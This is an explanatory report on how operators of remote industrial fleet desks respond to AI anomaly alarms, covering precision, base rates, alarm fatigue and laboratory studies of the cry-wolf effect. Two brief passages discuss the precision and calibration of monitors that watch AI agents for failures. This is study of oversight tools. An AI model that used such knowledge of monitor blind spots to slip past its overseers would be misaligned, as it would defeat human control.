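# How operators come to trust or ignore AI alarms across large industrial fleets

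## How a fleet alarm is produced and who receives it

A fleet alarm desk is a small group of people who look after many similar machines remotely. A model monitors the machines' sensor readings and raises an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern, and someone at the desk decides what to do about it. Turbine manufacturers, power companies and railways run such desks. Each monitored machine or component is called an asset, and all the assets watched by one model and one desk make up a fleet. The person who receives the alarms is the operator, whatever their job title. An alarm is a signal that the operator needs to do something.

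This arrangement saves a lot of labour. According to Siemens Gamesa's *Offshore service logistics*, over 130 experts in Brande, Denmark, monitor more than 10,000 wind turbines, each with about 300 sensors. That is about 77 turbines and 23,000 sensors per expert, even if all of them are working at once. Nobody can read that much data, so the experts mostly see what the model passes on to them. A correct alarm is therefore useful only if operators respond to it well. They will let a failing machine run if they have learned to ignore the model, or send crews out to sea for loose cables if they follow it without checking.

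### From sensor to repair

In a wind turbine, for example, the gearbox sits between the slow rotor and the fast generator. When one of its bearings begins to wear, friction warms the bearing and changes how the casing vibrates. Sensors pick up both effects. Temperature readings usually reach the monitoring desk through the turbine's SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition, the standard control and logging system on a wind farm), typically one every ten minutes.

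A bearing temperature of 68 °C does not by itself indicate a fault, because a healthy gearbox also runs hot in a strong wind on a summer afternoon. Engineers therefore train a model of normal behaviour on data from a period when the turbine was healthy. The model predicts the bearing temperature from inputs such as power output, rotor speed and outdoor temperature. Chesterman (2025), in a doctoral thesis on turbine drivetrains, builds a four-step pipeline on this idea. The first step models normal component temperatures from data that wind farms already keep. The pipeline must then detect abnormal behaviour and identify the type of failure from its pattern.

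The score is the gap between the sensor reading and the model's prediction, divided by the standard deviation of that gap on healthy data. Suppose the model predicts 62 °C for a gearbox and the sensor reads 68 °C, a gap of 6 °C. If the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, the score is 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold, so the same reading triggers an alarm at a threshold of 3 but not at 5. Working systems often average over hours or days and combine several sensors, but the logic is the same.

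Errors in sensor data can carry through to the alarm. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) traces both false alarms and missed faults to vibration signals corrupted by a broken sensor, a shutdown or a faulty recording. It proposes screening the signals before any diagnostic model uses them.

The work at the desk is less mechanical. Siemens Gamesa describes a vibration analyst who starts the morning with a list of "outlier alarms" and notices a 3.6-megawatt turbine in the North Sea. The suspect part was the main bearing, which supports the rotor shaft, rather than the gearbox, but the steps are the same. A small team studied the data, came to suspect minor damage, and told the customer, the site managers and the service engineers at the same time. They judged that the turbine could run for another six months without harm, so they could have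 just monitored it. But autumn winds would make a later trip difficult, and an engineer was due to travel out anyway, so they added the turbine to his round. The company's account ends before he inspects the bearing, so it doesn't establish whether the alarm was right, and many operators don't know that either when they close a case.

*Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) describes a turbine that showed anomalies between 28 February and 27 March 2023. It then stood still for maintenance, and a crew replaced the gearbox. The anomaly scores from two of the study's models briefly returned to normal after 1 March, so an operator who checked then would have had reasonable grounds to dismiss the alarm.

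### Hits, misses and how people respond to them

Once somebody knows the true state of the gearbox, every case falls into one of four boxes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real fault** | Hit: bearing wear pushes the score past the threshold, and the crew finds the wear. | Miss: a gear tooth cracks without warming the bearing, and the score stays low. |
| **No fault** | False alarm: a loose cable distorts the reading, and the crew finds a sound gearbox. | Correct silence: the gearbox runs hot on a windy day, as the model predicts, and no alarm sounds. |

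From the desk, a miss and a correct silence look identical until something breaks.

The hit rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). Precision is the share of alarms that are true, or hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* gives the same formula for positive predictive value, the medical term for precision. If a desk receives 20 gearbox alarms in a month and crews find damage behind 4 of them, precision is 20%. Siemens Gamesa advertises a hit rate of 99% for drivetrain damage, but a high hit rate doesn't guarantee high precision. A model that raised an alarm on every turbine every morning would have a hit rate of 100%, though most of its alarms would be false. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues,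 2025) reports that monitoring systems in the process industry catch most faults, yet fewer than 20% of their alarms count as informative.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases the model scores that are real faults. If 5 turbines in a fleet of 1,000 have gearbox damage in a given month, the base rate is 0.5%. The lower the base rate, the harder it is to keep false alarms from outnumbering correct ones.

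The remaining terms describe how operators respond to alarms. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, such as booking an inspection after a gearbox alarm. Reliance means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent, as when an operator stops looking through the temperature trends because the model has raised no alarms that week. Both are sensible habits if the model is accurate enough to justify them. Automation bias means following the system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. For example, an operator might send a crew to a gearbox without looking at the raw signal, which is one click away and shows the flat line of an unplugged sensor.

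Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. For example, an operator who has traced a dozen gearbox alarms to bad cables may leave the thirteenth until Monday. Ruskin and Bliss (2019), in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety*, similarly define it as a longer response time or a lower response rate. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications, found that many did not properly define the term, and proposed a definition that also includes sensory overload and emotional strain. The narrower, behavioural definition suits a fleet desk better because the desk's own log records response times but not strain.

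### How a fleet desk differs from a control room and a bedside

Most research on alarms comes from hospitals, and most industrial alarm standards come from plant control rooms. A fleet desk resembles neither very closely.

The most obvious difference is that a fleet operator cannot see or hear the asset. A nurse who hears a heart alarm can look at the patient, and if the patient is sitting up and talking, an electrode is probably at fault. A control-room operator can send a colleague to look at the pump. Even that short distance can cause problems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that when companies centralise control, communication often suffers and operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant, which a fleet operator never had.

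A remote monitoring centre can notice a problem before the plant's own operators do. GE describes an afternoon when its centre in Atlanta picked up a problem at a power station that seemed to be running normally. "The plant never felt it, never heard it, never saw anything," the manager said, and his engineers telephoned the plant's operators. Such a call works best when somebody on site can go and look. EPRI Journal (2018), the magazine of an American electricity research institute, describes a monitoring centre that noticed an 11,000-horsepower motor running warmer than expected and asked the plant to check an air filter that was not due for replacement for months. Dust from a nearby construction road had clogged the filter, so the centre quickly learned that it had been right. Offshore gearboxes have no staff beside them, so a similar check may have to wait for a boat.

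In a fleet, someone other than the operator usually sets the alarm threshold, too. In hospitals, Cosper, Zellinger and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Clinical Alarm Management*, urge letting nurses adjust alarm limits to the individual patient, within a policy. In process plants, the international alarm standard IEC 62682, whose definitions the OPC Foundation reproduces, includes a category for alarms whose limits the operator can change by hand. A nurse knows what lowering an oxygen limit by one point means. A fleet threshold, however, often applies to a score that combines many sensors, and the people who built the model tend to set the threshold, so an operator has little sense of what raising it from 3 to 3.5 would do. But in the workflow that Löwenmark and colleagues describe, analysts themselves write the alarm rules for each monitored component.

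At a bedside, staff often learn within minutes whether an alarm was right. A fleet operator may wait weeks for an inspection, and the result goes into a maintenance record that someone else keeps. How often the result gets back to the operator is poorly documented, but the state of the records is not encouraging. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) reports that a language model labelled 101 of a wind operator's work orders "Replace gearbox". People who knew the fleet thought the number was too high, and a closer reading found 48 main accounts of a replacement. The others included repeated accounts, plans, related work, and six orders that remained unresolved because they mentioned a replacement only in leftover alarm text or otherwise uninformative descriptions. If counting gearbox replacements takes a special review, an operator has little chance of tracing the outcome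 of a single alarm.

*Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that staff may mark a machine as faulty only once they can measure the effects or at the next inspection, and inspections can be far apart. An alarm that was correct but early then goes into the statistics as false, so a model that is better at giving early warning ends up with a worse record.

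Finally, the alarms arrive in one list. A control-room operator deals with a single plant, and HSE asks that every alarm there have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. On a fleet desk, consecutive alarms may concern turbines in different seas, with different ages and repair histories. Some desks shorten the list by ranking it. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily report at the French electricity company EDF that contains only the highest-ranked anomalies, to avoid tiring the experts who read it. That report covers production forecasts, not machine faults, but a ranked list of gearboxes would work in the same way. A mildly worn gearbox may then go unseen on a day when the rest of the fleet has many worse cases.

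Fleet alarms work on a longer time scale than control-room alarms, so the control-room vocabulary doesn't fit them well. exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's summary of the process-industry standards, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal to the operator that requires a timely response, and excludes information meant for engineers or maintenance staff. IEC 62682 uses "alert" for a condition that can require evaluation when time allows. By these definitions, much of what a fleet desk receives would be alerts, though the people at the desks call them alarms. Targets in control-room standards were written for responses within minutes, so they may not suit a fleet desk.

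### False alarms and nuisance alarms

A false alarm has no real fault behind it, while a nuisance alarm is correct but needs no action. If a crew has confirmed wear in a gearbox and booked the replacement for June, a model that still raises an alarm about the wear every morning in May is producing nuisance alarms. An annex to IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for medical alarms, similarly describes nuisance alarms as true positives that are unhelpful because they report something the operator already knows or does not need to know (copy hosted by Har-El).

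The distinction matters first because the two kinds of alarm need different fixes. Repairing a cable or retraining the model will stop a false alarm, but the repeat alarms about the gearbox in May need a rule that suppresses them once a repair is scheduled.

Some alarms are hard to classify as correct or false. EPRI Journal reports that during the extreme cold of the Polar Vortex, a monitoring centre received a "storm of unexpected alarms", and its staff then retrained the software to accept such temperatures. The equipment really was that cold, but nothing was broken, so the alarms were false only if an alarm is meant to indicate a fault rather than an unusual reading.

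Publications define false, nonactionable and nuisance alarms differently. Cosper and colleagues use "nonactionable" only for true alarms, while Ruskin and Bliss also use it for artefacts, such as when a surgical instrument mimics a heart rhythm. IEC 62682 defines a nuisance alarm as one that sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or fails to clear after the operator has responded. The definition in NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) includes alarms that require no operator action and alarms that repeat rapidly. An alarm caused by a loose cable on a gearbox sensor could therefore be called false in one paper, nonactionable in another and a nuisance alarm in a third.

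The measured precision of an alarm system depends heavily on which alarms count as correct. Suppose an operator receives 100 gearbox alarms in a month, of which 40 come from bad sensors, 45 reflect real wear that needs no action yet, and 15 lead to a repair. Precision is 60% if every technically correct alarm counts, but 15% if only those that lead to a repair count. Fixing every sensor would eliminate false alarms by the first measure, but the operator would still handle 60 alarms to find the 15 that matter. Research leans towards the first measure. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review, reports that most publications on reducing the number of alarms address only technical correctness, not clinical relevance.

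Judging alarms by whether they were actionable can also mislead. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. The similarity to the figure of under 20% for industrial monitoring shows very little, because that figure counts informative alarms, which is a different test. Under the medical standard, an alarm is actionable if it should lead to an intervention within a set time. Klopfenstein and colleagues need a rule that a computer can apply to millions of records, so they count an alarm as actionable if staff did intervene, and they do not count examining the patient or repositioning a sensor as an intervention. On a fleet desk, a rule like that would class an alarm as nonactionable if it led to an inspection that found early wear and staff sensibly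 left the gearbox running. It would also class a genuine alarm that everyone ignored as nonactionable, so severe alarm fatigue at a desk would look like poor alarm quality in its data.

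## Forecasting how many alarms will be false

A desk can estimate its precision before it receives any alarms if it knows the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy cases that raise an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that one healthy machine in a thousand raises an alarm each time the model scores the fleet, not that one alarm in a thousand is false. When faults are rare, the healthy machines that raise alarms can easily outnumber the faulty ones.

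### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate p, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. Out of all the cases the model scores, a fraction p × h are real faults that raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − p) × f are healthy cases that raise one. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given a fault into the chance of a fault given an alarm.

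Consider a fleet of 10,000 gearboxes with 200 real faults a year, and a model that scores every gearbox once a day. One gearbox on one day is an asset-day, so the model produces 3.65 million scores a year. To keep the sum simple, count each fault as a single asset-day on which the model either catches it or doesn't. The base rate is then 200 ÷ 3,650,000, or about 1 in 18,000. Suppose the threshold gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per asset-day:

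- True alarms: 200 × 0.9 = 180 a year.
- False alarms: 3,649,800 × 0.001 ≈ 3,650 a year.
- Precision: 180 ÷ (180 + 3,650) = 4.7%.

The operators would receive about ten alarms a day and find a real fault behind one in 21. Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Setting A in this table is the case above, and settings B and C use higher thresholds.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate per asset-day | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms a year | All alarms a year | Precision |
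|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 180 | 20 | 3,650 | 3,830 | 4.7% |
| B | 70% | 0.01% | 140 | 60 | 365 | 505 | 28% |
| C | 50% | 0.001% | 100 | 100 | 37 | 137 | 73% |

These rates are only illustrative, but Löwenmark and colleagues put informative alarms in the process industry at under 20%, which would fall between A and B. Precision rises so much from A to C because the false-alarm rate drops a hundredfold while the hit rate drops by less than half. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds of a fault multiplied by h ÷ f. With faults at 1 in 18,000, h ÷ f has to reach about 18,000 before half the alarms are true. At a 90% hit rate, that allows one false alarm in roughly 20,000 healthy asset-days.

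Setting C also misses half the faults, so precision means little without the hit rate. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a failure predictor that ran for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 graphics processors. Its developers set the threshold for high precision because every false alarm causes costly work. They report precision but not the hit rate, because the total number of failures is confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the predictor caught most failures or only the obvious ones.

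The number of faults is usually the least certain input. If the gearbox fleet has 100 faults a year instead of 200, precision at setting A falls to 2.4%, and with 400 faults it rises to 9%. The number of false alarms hardly changes in either case. A team that doesn't know its fault rate well can therefore forecast its workload at setting A much more accurately than the precision of its alarms.

The formula works on real data if the inputs are right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three datasets. In two of them, real events made up 100% and 82% of the cases, and precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, real events made up 10.5% of the cases, and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted. Anyone who expected the detector to keep its 95.5% precision on the third dataset would have overestimated it by a factor of five.

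### Larger fleets and more frequent scoring

Fleet size alone doesn't affect precision. If the company adds another 10,000 gearboxes of the same kind, faults double to 400 and healthy asset-days double as well. At setting A, the desk then receives 7,660 alarms a year instead of 3,830, and 4.7% of them are still true. Each operator receives twice as many alarms unless the company hires more operators.

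Adding machines that seldom fail, however, lowers precision. Suppose the 10,000 new assets are transformers with only 10 faults a year between them, and the model has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on them. They add 9 true alarms and 3,650 false ones. Precision falls to 2.5% across the whole desk and is 0.25% among the transformer alarms alone. An operator who sees transformer alarms and other alarms in one list has good reason to treat them differently.

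Scoring more often also lowers precision, because it adds healthy cases without adding faults. If the model scores the original fleet every hour and keeps the 0.1% false-alarm rate per score, it produces 240,000 scores and about 240 false alarms a day, or 87,600 false alarms a year. Even if hourly scoring caught all 200 faults, precision would be only 0.2%. A model that scores 24 times as often needs a false-alarm rate per score about 24 times lower to keep the daily number of false alarms the same.

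The base rate can vary a lot within one type of asset, too. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) studied the disk drives of a cloud storage company. Of the drives it followed for a year, the 6.7% that had already given a warning accounted for 42% of the failures. If the gearbox fleet split the same way, and setting A performed equally well on both groups, precision would be 24% among the previously warned gearboxes and 3% among the rest. Equal performance is a generous assumption, since a gearbox with a bad sensor may also have a history of warnings. Still, one precision figure for a whole fleet can hide large differences in how trustworthy the alarms are from group to group.

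### False alarms that arrive together

The 240 false alarms a day are 240 separate problems only if the errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm at 10:00 doesn't make another at 11:00 more likely. Errors on a real gearbox are rarely independent, because a loose cable or a heatwave can keep causing false alarms for hours or days.

Correlation of this kind changes how many gearboxes the alarms come from, but not the expected number of alarms, as long as the false-alarm rate per score stays at 0.1%. With independent errors, the 240 alarms would come from about 237 different gearboxes. If a faulty reading always lasted the whole day, they would come from 10 gearboxes, each raising 24 alarms. A desk that merges repeated alarms from one asset would therefore have between 10 and 237 cases a day.

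An operator would need to measure where its fleet falls in that range. Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, simulated a floating wind farm and ran 50 overlapping tests at every time step, one for each possible start time of a fault. They estimated that the 50 tests behaved like only 1.2 to 1.9 independent ones. If 24 hourly gearbox scores behaved like 2 independent ones, the desk would see about 20 cases a day. But hourly scores share less data than those overlapping tests, so the true number would probably be higher.

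Errors can also occur on many assets at once. At setting A with daily scoring, the fleet produces an average of ten false alarms a day. If they were independent, a day with more than 20 would come less than once a year. But suppose half the year's false alarms fall on ten days of extreme cold, much like the storm of alarms at the monitoring centre during the Polar Vortex. The desk would receive about 180 false alarms on each of those days and about 5 on each of the others. The yearly precision is the same in both cases, but a desk staffed for ten alarms a day would struggle to keep up on the cold days, when real faults may also be more likely.

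### Why test results look better than the desk's

Developers usually test a model on data that contains far more faults than a fleet does, because a test with only two faults can't measure a hit rate. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) deliberately balanced the wind-turbine benchmark in *CARE to Compare*, with 44 series of sensor data that lead up to a fault and 51 that show normal behaviour. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) points out that defects make up 37.9% of its power-line inspection benchmark, while reported rates on real lines are ten to a hundred times lower.

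Precision measured in such a test won't carry over to the fleet, even if the hit rate does. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports 96% accuracy on simulated aircraft engines. Its model caught 24 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and raised 3 false alarms, which the paper calls manageable. Precision was therefore 89%, and the false-alarm rate was 4%. On the gearbox fleet, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean 400 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 760 would be true.

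The same arithmetic applies to monitors that watch AI agents for failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), precision was 97% to 99% on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed. For more realistic failure rates, the paper calculates that a monitor that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

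Some tests use rarer faults, and precision drops in them. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) tested a detector on simulated engine data in which 0.8% of the readings were anomalous. The detector caught 98% of the anomalies and raised false alarms in only 3.4% of healthy windows, but its precision was 19.6%. The base rate in that test, about 1 in 125, was still far higher than 1 in 18,000.

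Most tests also include too little healthy operation to measure a low false-alarm rate. The 51 normal series in the benchmark by Gück and colleagues have at most 98 days of test data each, or about 5,000 turbine-days altogether. At setting B's rate, a model would raise, on average, half a false alarm in that time. If a model raised none, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%, by a standard rule of thumb. On 10,000 gearboxes, that would be six false alarms a day. Showing that a model meets setting C's rate would take about 300,000 asset-days without a false alarm.

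The fleet can supply that much data. If the company runs the model silently for a month, recording alarms without sending them to operators, it collects 300,000 asset-days. But thousands of gearboxes running in the same warm June share similar conditions, so their results aren't independent, and they don't show how the model performs in winter. A silent run through several seasons is much more useful than a short run on more machines.

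Differences in weather, load or wear can also make a threshold wrong from the start. Martín Gómez and colleagues set their threshold using 600 seconds of healthy data and report detailed results only for a mean wind speed of 13 metres per second. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports an example from a monitor that checks the actions of AI maintenance agents. In one simulated fleet, the monitor was set to stop 5% of sound actions by mistake but stopped about 10%. The paper concludes that the calibration data has to come from the conditions in which the monitor will operate.

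Finally, false-alarm rates can't be compared without their units. The simulated wind farm's rate of about 0.08% isn't directly comparable with setting A's 0.1%, because the wind farm's rate is per time step. Even at just one step a second, 0.08% would be 69 false alarms per turbine per day, though many would come in long runs. The simulation also had nine faults in 13 minutes across seven turbines, and the detector missed three of them. The paper presents the detector as a general one to run beside specialised ones, not as a safety system on its own, and the results support that.

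### What security centres have measured

Industrial companies publish little about the precision of their fleet alarms. Better evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts review alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. Like operators at a fleet desk, these analysts must find the very few events that matter among an enormous number of harmless ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the argument for a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000, a little over a third of the gearbox fleet's. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are true. Axelsson also expected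 the problem to get worse because, as with hourly scoring, faster computers would log more records without a matching rise in attacks.

His numbers were assumptions, but later measurements are even less encouraging. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined 14.4 million alarms from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, about 1 in 13,000, came from attacks that succeeded. A single attack produced 1,101 of those, and without it the share would have been about one in a million.

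Most of the other alarms had correctly detected something. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, many of which the centre blocked automatically. Another 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detected activity that had a legitimate reason. Fleet operators would call these nuisance alarms. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Precision was therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too.

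A few causes produced most of the benign triggers. Security tests by outside firms set off 2.7 million alarms, and failures in the logging software set off 2.6 million. Fixing or filtering those two causes would have removed about a third of all the alarms. Yang and colleagues also found that, over a longer period, the network alarms failed to reveal 4 of 11 successful attacks despite their volume.

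*On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), which found a similar imbalance at another centre, misreports the Illinois data as 115 million alarms and 227 attacks over four years. The 227 attacks span twenty years, and only 11 of them fall within the period of the alarms.

The best-known false-alarm figure in this field, 99%, is one analyst's estimate for his own security centre. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) report it in *99% False Positives*, for which they surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. One survey respondent also reported 1 real threat in 100 alarms, but another reported 50 in 200, or 75% false. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers rather than faulty tools. For example, one customer sold a type of folding table whose name matched a database command used in attacks, so every sale raised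 an alarm.

Test data has the same bias in security as in industry. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) compiled eight sets of alarms in which the share of true ones ranged from 1% to 98%. The share was 3% in a 27-day recording and 98% in a 19-minute one. They left out another set of about 130,000 alarms because only two came from an attack, which would have made their performance measures unstable. The decision was sensible, but the excluded set was the one most like the alarms in a working centre.

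Some systems achieve high precision. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), 80.1% of the 1,088 alarms that customers graded were true. The tool searches for further signs of attack within incidents already under investigation, so its base rate of real attacks is probably much higher than that of a sensor monitoring all traffic. Customers graded alarms sparsely and unevenly, and the ungraded ones may have been false more often.

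Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications and still consider the low base rate a main cause of alert fatigue. They cite the same 0.01% figure from Illinois for the share of alarms tied to real attacks, and few of the studies they reviewed tested a system in a live centre.

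## Predicting how operators respond to false and missed alarms

People who work with an alarm system soon form and act on an idea of how often it is right, even if nobody tells them its precision. Most of the evidence on how they act comes from laboratory experiments in which students answer alarms while doing another task. The results are fairly consistent in showing that when most alarms are false, people stop answering many of the ones they can't check. The results are less consistent on whether false alarms also make people trust the system less when it is silent, and none of the experiments approaches the scale of a fleet.

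### How often people answer doubtful alarms

People respond more weakly to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in a 1984 book of experiments, starting with a simple threat and gradually making the situation more complicated. Later researchers gave participants other work to do at the same time, which is closer to an operator's job.

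In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of participants answered alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none.

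When few alarms are true, matching wastes most of the model's correct detections. If one in five alarms is true, a matching operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones will act on one in five, and so catch only one in five of the detected faults. In the fleet of 10,000 gearboxes, this would reverse the order of the three threshold settings, and the setting with the lowest hit rate would protect the most gearboxes. At setting A the model detects 180 faults a year, but matching operators would act on 4.7% of the alarms and catch about 8 of those faults. At setting B they would catch 39 of 140, and at setting C 73 of 100. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the calculation assumes that operators don't check any alarms and setting A's precision is far below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested.

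People also answer doubtful alarms more slowly. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which participants mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true. They became clearly slower when only 25% were true, the lowest share tested. A few seconds make no difference to a gearbox that can run for another six months, but a slow response may mean that the person has put the alarm behind other work, which could delay action by days on a fleet desk.

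Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order supplies while a monitoring system showed a red or green light for each container of product, at about six containers a minute. They had five seconds to send a container back for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% for every group. Precision ranged from 10% to 90% across groups only because the share of bad containers differed.

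In the experiment where participants had no way to check a container, the group with 10% precision ended up answering about 16% of alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% precision answered nearly all of them. One group thus mostly ignored the same detector that another group obeyed. Operators could likewise start ignoring most alarms from a trusted gearbox model if their company moves it to transformers, which seldom fail, even if the model itself doesn't change.

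Across all the groups, 35 of 56 people followed an all-or-nothing policy, even though the averages look like probability matching. Among the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some of them, and 3 answered every one. All-or-nothing responding was far less common in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, at 10%. A later review by Bliss suggests that the difference may depend on whether people can check alarms against other information. In his own studies, at most 12% of participants were all-or-nothing when they could, but up to 52% were when they couldn't.

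If a desk's log shows that 30% of alarms lead to action, each operator may be acting on three in ten, or a few may be acting on every alarm while the others have stopped responding.

### When people ignore alarms and when they check them

Ignoring alarms can be the rational choice. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and operators can't tell which. An operator who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, one who answers a random 30% of them is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and one who answers them all is right 30% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to ignore every alarm when precision is below 50% and answer every alarm when it is above. Ignoring alarms also frees time for other work. In the experiment without checks, the groups with precision of 50% or less completed more of the arithmetic than the others.

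On a real fleet the two mistakes don't cost the same. If an inspection costs €2,000 and catching a fault early saves €100,000, acting on an alarm pays whenever precision is above 2%, so even setting A's alarms, at 4.7%, are worth inspecting. But the consequences for the operator are different. Each false alarm takes an hour of the operator's day and some of the site manager's goodwill, while the operator may never hear about a fault they let pass. An operator can therefore act rationally in ignoring alarms, even when the company loses gearboxes as a result.

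Manzey and colleagues conclude that when people can't check alarms and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, the company should order them to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with pilots and collision-avoidance warnings. When most alarms are true and no check is possible, they see no real need for a person to decide, because people will act on all of them anyway. Under this order, operators no longer have to judge which alarms to answer, but they still have to do the work that ten alarms a day create.

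People have much less reason to ignore alarms when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new participants a button that opened an image of the container. The image always showed the container's true state, but each check took about eight seconds, during which the participant couldn't do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Participants whose alarms had 10% or 30% precision checked most of them, even though most checks revealed a false alarm, and they made the right decision on 98% and 95% of alarms, respectively. The group with 70% precision was right on only 82%, because its members more often acted without checking.

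Checking slowed participants down. Those whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. But when the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds for another 60 people, the pattern hardly changed, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Adding a third task had a larger effect. Another 60 participants had the eight-second check but also had to replace coolant in the plant while handling the alarms and the arithmetic. At 10% precision, these participants ignored most alarms. This table gives the most common response to an alarm in three of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

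| Precision | No check possible | Eight-second check | Eight-second check and a third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore nearly all, or answer some | Check | Check |
| 50% | Answer some | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act |

Participants in the 30% group checked more than those in the 70% group, although a guess was equally likely to be wrong in both. They seem to have minded a miss more than a false alarm, even though the penalty for each was two points. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the chemical plant story may have encouraged this, or that people generally find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a warning.

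A fleet operator can usually open the raw signal too, but it is much less conclusive. The laboratory image was always right, whereas a vibration trend may leave an experienced analyst unsure. The laboratory results are therefore probably close to the best that checking can achieve. They still suggest that giving operators quick access to the raw data from the alarm, and enough time to use it, will do more to prevent the cry-wolf effect than telling them to take alarms seriously.

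In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 495 alarms that warned professional air traffic controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more alarms unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alarms or answered them late. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by much the same team, counts 497 alarms at five facilities, 47% of them false, and also finds no cry-wolf effect.

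Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alarm sounded. They were already watching the same aircraft on radar, so they could tell which conflicts were real without the alarm. Precision was also between 42% and 72%, well above what most fleets can expect. The field study is good evidence that having about half of alarms turn out false doesn't necessarily stop people from responding well when they can see the situation for themselves. A turbine operator doesn't have that view until an alarm prompts them to look. The closest comparison in the study is the conflicts that controllers found hard to visualise. In those cases, they depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alarms, which would be a problem for remote operators.

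### Whether false alarms also damage trust in silence

Joachim Meyer, who distinguished compliance from reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004, argued that the two respond to different errors. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alarm less likely to be true, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less likely to be correct. If he is right, operators at a desk with many false alarms and few misses will be slow to answer alarms but won't waste time checking machines that haven't raised an alarm.

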